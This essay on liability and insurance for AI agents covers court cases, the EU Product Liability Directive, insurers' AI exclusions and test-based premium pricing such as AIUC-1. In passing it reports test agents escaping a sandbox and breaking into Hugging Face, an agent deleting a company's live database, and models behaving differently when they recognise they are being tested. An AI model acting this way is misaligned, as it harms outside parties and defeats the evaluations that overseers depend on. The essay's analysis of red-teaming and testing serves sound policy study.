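The arguments about liability, insurance and safe harbours mostly assume that someone will owe money when an agent causes harm. For that to happen, the victim must first find a company to sue. That company may then try to recover the money from a supplier under a contract, or from an insurer under a policy. At either step, the loss can stay with a party that had little control over the agent's tests or permissions.

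### The company that put the agent to work

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot with no tools. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow that, and Air Canada refused to pay. It told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

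Air Canada had to pay about C$812 for a wrong answer from its chatbot. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places that sum at the bottom of a range of AI losses that runs up to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An airline won't redesign its testing to save C$812, and most people who lose that much never sue. If the same wrong answer misled 500 passengers and two of them went to the tribunal, the airline would pay for less than 1% of the harm. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Still, the ruling puts responsibility on the deployer, which chose to let the chatbot answer questions about fares.

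California has since ruled out a similar excuse by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to model developers, agent vendors and deployers, but it doesn't make any of them liable. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that another company was at fault. The statute therefore does little for the victims in Weil's phishing example, who may be unable to show that anyone was careless.

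Courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the organisation that deploys it responsible for the output, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Deployers usually aren't strictly liable, so the victim has to show something like carelessness or a misleading statement. This gives a deployer some reason to limit what its agent can do, but less reason to test it, because the deployer often can't see how the model was trained.

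### Whether victims can sue the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* is the case about vendors that is furthest along. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, rather than the employers that used its screening tools. He claims that the tools discriminated against him and other job applicants by race, age and disability.

In July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but it let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Workday later argued that under California's employment discrimination law it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument too in June 2026. A company in Workday's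 position is directly liable for its own part in hiring decisions.

Both rulings came before any trial, and nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated. Workday has asked Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of what could be millions of applicants, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. Workday also wants her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Lin is due to hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

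The size of the case may affect Workday's incentives more than the legal theory does. One rejected applicant's claim would cost the company little, but millions of claims could cost as much as a great deal of testing. Workday already says that it rigorously tests its products for bias, so it sees its tests as part of its defence. That gives it a reason to run them and keep the results, contrary to the worry that liability makes companies avoid written evidence.

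The theory may not extend to many other cases, though, because it depends on discrimination laws that can apply to someone who acts for an employer. A shopper whose bank details leaked through a refund agent would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and proving carelessness could be much harder.

### An agent on someone else's website

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to use her Amazon account when Amazon objects. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

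Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity had built the assistant. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

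So the user's permission was probably enough under the anti-hacking law, at least for this design. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) emphasises that the judges kept their opinion narrow. The judges also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service.

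Amazon has since relied more on those terms. In September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the assistant works differently on those devices, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Perplexity there.

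The ruling moves some legal risk towards users, who agreed to Amazon's terms, probably without reading them. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. Such lawsuits would be a poor way to make agents safer, because shoppers can't test the assistant and can do little to limit its permissions except not use it.

The case has also given companies a reason to change their designs. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that they face less risk under the anti-hacking law if the user's own device stays the point of contact with other companies' systems. But this design doesn't necessarily make an agent less likely to buy the wrong thing or leak a password. It is a small example of the kind of precaution Schwarcz and Wolff fear, which protects against lawsuits without preventing accidents.

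The ruling offers little guidance on the Hugging Face break-in, because no user had sent the agents. The anti-hacking law also punishes only intentional access, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to leave the sandbox. A lawsuit over that incident would probably have to allege carelessness, and the Ninth Circuit did not address whether such a claim would succeed.

### What the European directive covers

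The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is closer to what Weil wants. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a person harmed by an agent could have a claim against the developer of the model inside it. A company that substantially modified the product could also be liable.

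The directive also addresses the victim's lack of evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, provided the order is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect in other cases, such as when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. These rules make it risky to withhold a bad evaluation. A company that never ran the evaluation has nothing to withhold, but it may struggle to rebut a presumption of defect.

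The directive's main weakness for agents is that it limits who can claim and for what. Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they used it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they didn't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. So it wouldn't have helped Lemkin if his business database had stayed lost, and it wouldn't compensate shoppers if thieves stole their money after the refund agent leaked their bank details. It could compensate someone if an agent deleted their family photographs.

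The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. A model developer might well try this argument when an agent fails in a way that no existing test detects, which is where Weil wants developers to invent better tests.

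CSIS doubts that the directive will change much, because its 1985 predecessor produced few cases and even fewer successful claims. That record may be too pessimistic a guide, since the new directive adds rules on software and disclosure, but the old law's limits on claims for financial loss remain.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. It could have helped people recover some of the losses that the product directive excludes. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law. Britain has a similar gap, since its law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product and an injured person usually has to prove negligence.

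### What customers sign away

Contracts shield model developers from much of the cost. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. According to Gallagher Re, AI vendors typically cap their liability at 12 months' fees and make no promise about how well the system will perform.

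Suppose the refund agent's vendor pays a developer $120,000 a year for its model, and a weakness in the model lets thieves steal the $5 million. If the shoppers recover everything from the vendor, the vendor can recover at most $120,000 from the developer, or 2.4% of the loss. Now suppose a better evaluation of the model, again costing $60,000, would have cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 4% to 2.5%. For this one customer, the evaluation would prevent $75,000 of expected harm but save the developer only $1,800, which is 1.5% of $120,000. The developer would need 34 such customers to recover the cost of the evaluation.

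Large developers have far more than 34 customers, so a cap doesn't remove their reason to run tests that protect all their customers at once. The cap matters more for safeguards that help only a few customers, such as a test of how the model handles one hospital's unusual records. The developer may also lose customers after a bad failure, and no cap limits that loss.

Intellectual property is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover their customers against certain claims that the AI infringed someone's rights, a promise called an indemnity. CSIS notes that these indemnities don't cover injury, fraud, cyberattacks or harm from an agent's autonomous actions. Developers therefore accept some of their customers' legal risks, but not yet the ones that would give them more reason to test agents. Even large companies report accepting terms from AI developers that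 they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell the best models.

A cap binds only the people who agreed to it. If the shoppers never signed anything with the model developer, they can sue the developer for the whole $5 million, whatever the vendor's contract says. The European directive goes further than Weil and Arnold's exception for third parties by forbidding any contractual limit on an injured person's claim.

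But a victim with no contract isn't always better off than a customer. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss, and the victim has no contractual right to see records. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI hadn't agreed to either when CSIS published its account. A small firm in the same position, less able to attract attention and hire lawyers, might never learn which company to ask.

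### Silent coverage

Whoever owes money will look for an insurance policy that covers it. Most existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. For example, a policy that covers a doctor's professional mistakes will normally cover a mistake caused by an AI tool. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to the insurance broker Aon, cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has published a similar estimate for agents. Both companies earn money by arranging insurance, but it isn't surprising that policies written before agents were common don't mention them.

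An example in the National Law Review shows how uncertain this cover can be. An AI scribe invents an important detail in the notes of a medical consultation, the doctor doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's professional liability policy should cover the claim as ordinary malpractice. It's less clear who pays if the scribe's note goes straight into a prescription order that no human reads. General liability insurance, which covers a business for injuries and property damage it causes to others, usually excludes professional services. Cyber policies mainly cover breaches and attacks. The scribe's vendor may have its own insurance, but its contract with the doctor may cap what the doctor can recover.

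A group of corporate security chiefs who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may refuse to pay for damage caused by a rogue agent.

Silent coverage gives the policyholder very little reason to be careful with AI, because a company could double its agents' permissions without its premium changing. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't assess or price AI risks. Respondents to a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market said that insurers collect little information on how customers use AI.

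### The new exclusions

Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy when they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to coverage for a company's products and finished work.

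These exclusions may make little difference for many agent failures. General liability policies cover physical injuries and damage to tangible property, and insurers began removing cover for lost electronic data years ago. A company whose agent deletes a customer's database or sends a payment to a thief may therefore have had no cover under such a policy even without these exclusions. The exclusions matter more if an agent controls a machine or defames someone.

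Berkley, an American insurer, has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could exclude a claim over a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot, even if the policyholder used no AI. Courts may read it more narrowly, because they interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and wording this broad could include predictive text. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that it may be hard to prove whether AI had any role in a cyberattack.

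State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. In April 2026 The Information reported that they had approved more than 80% of requests to do so, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not add it to its policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and told the Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Nobody seems to have published how many customers have lost cover.

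An exclusion aimed at agents may come next. ISO confirmed in July 2026, shortly before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, that it was drafting one, and in October its parent company Verisk said it was still considering the idea. That month Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise its clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. As the largest insurance broker, Marsh can take a lot of business away from an insurer. It also works for the companies that buy insurance, so its opposition is unsurprising. Still, Studer concedes in the letter that agents create new risks that brokers, insurers and clients will have to work out together.

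### How much cover a company can buy

A few insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company arranges up to $50 million, and Armilla, a smaller specialist, offers up to $25 million. These limits are all well above the refund agent's $5 million theft, so they aren't the main obstacle for an ordinary agent vendor.

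The available cover is tiny for the largest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but Aon also says that the industry lacks the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are insurers wholly owned by the companies they insure. Trout would not allow captives to satisfy an insurance mandate. Mutuals and government backstops are still only proposals.

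When policy limits are small, developers still have their own money at risk, but insurers have less influence over them, because a developer that refuses an intrusive inspection loses only a small part of the cover it needs.

Some AI policies leave out many deployers, even though deployers could most easily narrow an agent's permissions. In October 2024 the large insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance, but only for companies that build or run their own models, not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. Insurers find it easier to assess a company that controls its model.

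### Does an exclusion make a company more careful?

An exclusion leaves a company to pay for the excluded accidents itself, which should make it more careful. It may also remove the only outsider with a reason to inspect the company's agents, the insurer. Which effect is larger depends mainly on what the policy did before the exclusion.

The refund vendor that can pay the full $5 million skips the evaluation if it has insurance at a flat premium, but buys the evaluation if it is uninsured. Silent coverage has the same effect as a flat premium, so an exclusion makes this vendor more careful. The exclusion doesn't end any inspections, because the insurer wasn't doing any.

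The vendor with only $2 million skips the evaluation with or without the exclusion, but the exclusion leaves the shoppers worse off. After a theft, the silent policy would have paid everything above the deductible. With the exclusion, the shoppers can recover at most $2 million and lose the other $3 million. At a 4% yearly chance of theft, their uncompensated losses average $120,000 a year.

So the first reading seems right about established companies with silent cover, and the second about the specialist policies that might replace it. The Journal reports that insurers often underwrite those policies by running simulations to see how often the AI makes mistakes, and calls this a de facto audit. Armilla requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. The insurer Beazley has begun to ask companies structured questions about how they govern their AI before offering them cover. If an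 exclusion leads a vendor to replace a silent policy with one of these, the insurer will inspect the vendor. Cyber insurance developed roughly this way. Insurers first excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber policies, though they didn't inspect customers seriously until much later.

This only works if the company knows about the exclusion. A risk manager who overlooks a new clause at renewal will think the company is still covered and take no extra care. The National Law Review article warns about this, and also warns that an insurer may later try to cancel the policy if the company described its use of AI inaccurately on the application. The application form could therefore do some good, since someone has to find out what agents the company is running to fill it in.

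Individual executives could also risk losing cover. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse directors' and officers' cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He was writing about the voluntary agreement on controls that several AI companies signed in September, which he thought insurance could strengthen. Executives might respond by fixing such problems, but they might also make it harder for staff to report them.

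### Where the loss ends up

The table follows the cost in four situations. It assumes standard contract terms and no special insurance for AI.

| Situation | Whom the victim can pursue | What limits the claim | Who probably bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the live data of the company using it | The agent vendor, under their contract | A cap of about a year's fees | The company using the agent, unless its own cyber policy covers lost data |
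| A refund agent leaks shoppers' bank details and thieves empty their accounts | The shop, the agent vendor and perhaps the model developer | The shoppers usually have to prove carelessness, and the vendor may not have the money | The shop or vendor and its insurer if the shoppers win; otherwise the shoppers or their banks |
| A defective AI scribe, sold after 9 December 2026, leads to a patient's injury in the EU | The scribe's manufacturer, without proof of carelessness | The patient has to show a defect and a causal link, though courts can presume them | The manufacturer and any insurer that hasn't excluded AI |
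| A developer's agents break into an unrelated company during a test | The developer | No contractual cap, but no agreed right to records or payment either | The company they broke into, until the developer settles or loses in court |

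## Whether test results can set a price for an agent's risk

Insurers that sell specialist AI policies often test a customer's AI before they quote a price. Basing the premium on these tests rewards a vendor for making its agent safer only if the results distinguish safer agents from riskier ones.

Trout and colleagues think tests can price an agent's risk better than records of past claims, which insurers normally rely on. Agents change so quickly that those records soon describe products no longer sold, while a test measures the current agent. Tests can also distinguish between two agents built on the same model, which may fail at very different rates because their vendors gave them different instructions and safeguards.

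### From questionnaire to retest

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, start with a questionnaire. They ask whether the agent deals with the public, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. Trout and colleagues suggest also asking who manages AI risk at the company and how much that person knows about it.

An auditor then checks the answers, because cyber insurers found that customers often answer such questionnaires incorrectly. The auditor might look at the code, the results of earlier tests, the incident logs and the plan for responding to a failure.

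Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks. They make agents easy to compare but are little help in predicting how an agent will do in a particular job. Performance evaluations indicate how often an agent fails at its own work, and red teaming helps show how bad a failure could be. When several agents work together, testers can also use chaos testing, in which they feed false data from one agent to the others to see whether the error spreads.

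To turn all this into a score, Trout and colleagues recommend that a body similar to the Insurance Services Office develop a rating schedule for agents. That office rates American communities' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge less where the rating is better.

The insurer then sets the premium, and the tests start again, perhaps every three months. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A vendor that doesn't fix what the auditors found would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

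### What goes into the premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The table defines the inputs and gives invented figures for the refund agent's everyday mistakes.

| Input | What it measures | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The average cost of a failure | $500 |
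| Probability | The chance of a failure each time someone uses the agent | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Exposure | How much people use the agent in a year | 1 million conversations |
| System specifications | Features and safeguards that make losses more or less likely | 0.8, for a good defence against prompt injection |
| Sector | How costly errors tend to be in that line of business | 1.5, because it handles payments |
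| Accumulation loading | The risk that one cause produces losses at many customers at once | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit | 10% |

The first three inputs give an expected loss of $50,000 a year (100 failures at $500 each). The next three raise it to $72,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $80,000. Without the defence against prompt injection, the premium would be $100,000, so the defence saves the vendor $20,000 a year.

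Insurers can estimate some of these inputs much more reliably than others. They can get exposure from usage records if the model's supplier shares them. They can often estimate severity from accidents that didn't involve AI, since reproducing someone's copyrighted text costs about as much in court whether an agent or an employee did it. But Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely include dollar amounts. They consider probability harder to estimate than severity, and would use performance evaluations until there are enough claims to base estimates on.

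The multipliers for system specifications, sector and accumulation are mostly matters of judgement. Trout and colleagues say the insurer should adjust for features associated with lower risk even when nobody can measure how much they help. The insurer could also count a safeguard twice. If the testers tried the refund agent with its defence switched on, the 1-in-10,000 failure rate already includes some of the defence's benefit, and the insurer shouldn't take off another 20% for it.

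The size of the discounts matters as much as their accuracy. Trout and colleagues report that engineering inspections can change a nuclear plant's premium by up to about 40%, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. The refund vendor discussed earlier has a 4% yearly risk of a $5 million theft and a $250,000 deductible, so its flat premium would be $190,000 if the premium equalled the insurer's expected claims. A 25% discount would save the vendor $47,500, less than the $56,250 it needs for the $60,000 evaluation to pay for itself. A 40% discount would save it $76,000, which is enough. So even a discount as large as those cyber insurers give might not lead this vendor to pay for the evaluation.

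### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The best-known attempt at test-based pricing comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025, along with audits and insurance. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) repeats the company's claim that the cost and availability of the insurance depend directly on the audit results.

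AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Some require paperwork, such as a plan for when the agent fails. Others require technical safeguards, such as a filter for made-up answers, and tests of whether those safeguards work.

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorized to assess companies against the standard, describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the vendor fill them, and then test the agent for made-up answers, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to attack. An outside firm then audits the vendor to judge whether it meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. BSI, the British standards organisation, offers similar audits (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

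The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. AIUC's founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the vendor pays for the certificate. Kvist broadly confirmed a price range of five to six figures. The host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC.

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice software, announced on 11 February that it had received the first policy based on the certificate. It says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The insurance can cover cases where an agent gives a customer wrong information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says it can also cover data leaks.

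Neither company appears to have published the premium, policy limit, exclusions or claims record. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it gives no failure count. The policy is evidence that an insurer will sell cover to a vendor that passes such tests, but not yet that the price depends on the results, because nobody outside the two companies can tell what ElevenLabs would have paid if its agents had failed twice as often.

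It's also unclear how much the tests show about any one of the more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, which customers set up for their own purposes, such as sales or scheduling. ElevenLabs says an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification, so at least a quarter of the work depends on the customer. One customer, whose agent answers questions about property, finished that work in four weeks.

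### How other sellers of AI cover compare

Armilla, the smaller specialist, ties its cover more closely to how well the AI performs. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a policy that pays legal fees and damages when a customer or someone else sues over an AI tool that underperformed. Several insurers at Lloyd's carry the risk. Deciding whether a tool has underperformed requires a measure of its normal performance, so tests may affect whether the insurers pay a claim as well as what they charge. Armilla now lists agent mistakes separately, including wrong decisions and failures to pass a problem on to a person.

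Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), is much larger than AIUC and Armilla and also sells AI cover through partners. Souter (2026) reports in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that one of these products covers AI vendors for up to $15 million in losses that ordinary cyber and professional policies don't address. Munich Re can use its own money to pay claims on an AI policy, whereas AIUC and Armilla mainly select and price risks for other insurers.

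A newer company, Klaimee, asks 30 questions about how a vendor governs its agent, runs more than 100 test attacks on the agent, and promises a decision within 24 hours, compared with four to eight weeks for AIUC-1. The amount of testing seems to vary about fiftyfold between sellers of broadly similar cover, so a vendor that wants an easy test can already find one.

### What 5,000 clean tests can show

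An insurer that sees an agent pass 5,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate is at most about 0.06%, assuming for now that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations. An agent with that failure rate would have a 99.94% chance of passing each test and about a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 (0.9994^5,000). A higher rate would make a perfect result even less likely. But even at 0.06%, a million conversations would include about 600 failures.

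Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same answer. The table shows the results of this shortcut for other test sizes, along with the refund agent's premium at the highest failure rate each test result allows, calculated with the formula and other inputs above.

| Tests, all passed | Highest likely failure rate | Failures in a million conversations | Premium at that rate |
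|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $24 million |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | $480,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 | $48,000 |

Insurers would price this policy using whatever else they knew about similar agents, and none would charge $24 million. A perfect score on 100 tests would hardly change their estimates. Even after 5,000 clean tests, the fair price could be $80,000, $480,000 or almost nothing.

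A small number of tests also may not show which of two agents is safer. Suppose one agent fails once in 10,000 conversations and another fails five times as often. In 5,000 tests, the safer agent would fail 0.5 times on average and the riskier one 2.5 times. In almost one comparison in five, the riskier agent would do at least as well as the safer one, and its vendor could get the same discount or a larger one. With 50,000 tests each, this would almost never happen. Software can run most of these tests, so adding more may be fairly cheap, and sample size is probably the easiest of the problems to solve.

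A large total can include few tests of each kind of problem. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly over their 14 categories, each category had about 417. Passing every test in one category would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.7% for that kind of problem, more than ten times the overall figure.

The tests probably aren't independent either. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI testing, points out that many of the 5,000 scenarios are versions of the same attack. In the extreme case, the tests might be 50 tricks in 100 wordings each, and an agent that resists one wording of a trick would resist the other 99. The insurer would then effectively have 50 tests, and a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

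### Rare failures and real conversations

The count of failures also leaves out what each one costs. If each of the 600 failures sent a shopper an extra $40, the total loss would be $24,000. If one leaked the shoppers' bank details and led to the $5 million theft, the total would be more than $5 million, over 200 times as much. Both totals are consistent with the same 5,000 clean tests.

Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to estimate an upper limit on the damage an agent could cause. If skilled attackers try for weeks and can't get the refund agent to reveal bank details, a very large loss becomes less likely. But the attackers can try only the methods they know, and the worst outcome also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that has no access to bank details can't leak them, and an insurer can check its access without running any tests.

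In The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani suggests making severity easier to handle with policies that pay an agreed sum, such as $1 million, when the AI has clearly behaved in a way it wasn't supposed to. The insurer would know the cost of each claim and would only have to estimate how likely a claim is. But the vendor or its victims would bear any loss beyond the agreed sum, so the uncertainty about severity would mostly move from the insurer to them.

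A failure rate from hostile tests may also overstate the risk in ordinary use, since most shoppers aren't trying to trick the refund agent. But it understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try again. If a single attack works 0.06% of the time, someone who makes 5,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse the method that worked. Trout and colleagues warn that a refusal that holds on the first request often weakens by the tenth, so short tests may also miss failures that long conversations produce.

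More tests of the same kind would not solve these problems, because an insurer could be extremely confident about how an agent handles 50,000 simulated conversations and still misjudge the losses from real ones.

### Agents that change and vendors that prepare

A test result applies to the version of the agent that was tested. If the vendor switches to a new model a week after the quarterly test, the insurer may charge a premium based on the old model for almost three months. Trout and colleagues propose that model developers and cloud providers share data with insurers, including which model version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on, and which tools its agents call. An insurer could then order a new test when something important changed. Developers and cloud providers would have to cooperate, though they have their own customers to protect, and the idea is still mostly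 a proposal.

Trout and colleagues cite American cyber insurers as evidence that this sort of attention saves insurers money. On average, the best-performing quarter of insurers paid out a 29% smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market did, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened during the surge in ransomware. They infer that careful selection and required controls reduced losses. Some of the gap must be luck, however, because ranking insurers by their results would show a gap even if they were all equally careful. It would be more convincing to rank insurers by how thoroughly they inspect their customers and then compare their claims.

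Vendors can also prepare for the tests. Kvist says in The Cognitive Revolution that agents sometimes fail up to 25% of attacks of a certain kind in the first round, and that AIUC often sees those rates fall by 90% after the vendor adds safeguards. If that is accurate, the process finds serious weaknesses that vendors are willing to fix, which is the most encouraging evidence so far that certification improves testing. But the figures come from the company that sells the certificate, without published data. An agent whose failure rate fell from 25% to 2.5% would also still be unsafe against a persistent attacker, who would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

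A 90% fall is also less impressive if both rounds use the same attacks, because a vendor could block the particular phrases that got through without fixing the underlying weakness. Labenz raised this in the interview and described a paper in which human attackers got past essentially every defence they tried. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks every quarter, but admitted that there is no neat rule for when to stop. AIUC could find out how much of the improvement is real by keeping some attacks back for the final round and comparing the agent's failure rates on those and on the repeated attacks.

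Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test, which could make any of these figures too favourable.

A vendor can influence the result before testing starts. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about such certificates, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure for handling a vendor that fails a quarterly test.

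Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 certification is that its customers ask for it. If a hospital won't buy a scheduling agent without a certificate, the vendor will pay for the tests even if its insurance premium doesn't fall. But the vendor then has no financial reason to do more than pass.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, authorizes the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the ratings turned out to be too generous. A vendor that pays AIUC for a certificate also wants to pass, and AIUC wants the vendor's business again next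 year.

The outside auditors only partly solve this. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. But AIUC runs the adversarial tests after helping the vendor prepare for them, so its tests partly assess its own advice. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and Zeltser notes that competition for repeat business has already damaged the credibility of similar certificates in cybersecurity.

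AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Kvist argues in The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agency Moody's lost nothing directly when the bonds it had rated went bad. By contrast, insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies. Dattani says AIUC would earn much less or nothing if losses were large.

AIUC's founders said they planned for it to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies and chooses customers on behalf of the insurers who pay the claims. Mindgard says AIUC now operates this way and earns a commission on premiums, possibly with a further commission that depends on losses. The strength of the founders' argument depends on the exact terms, which don't seem to be public.

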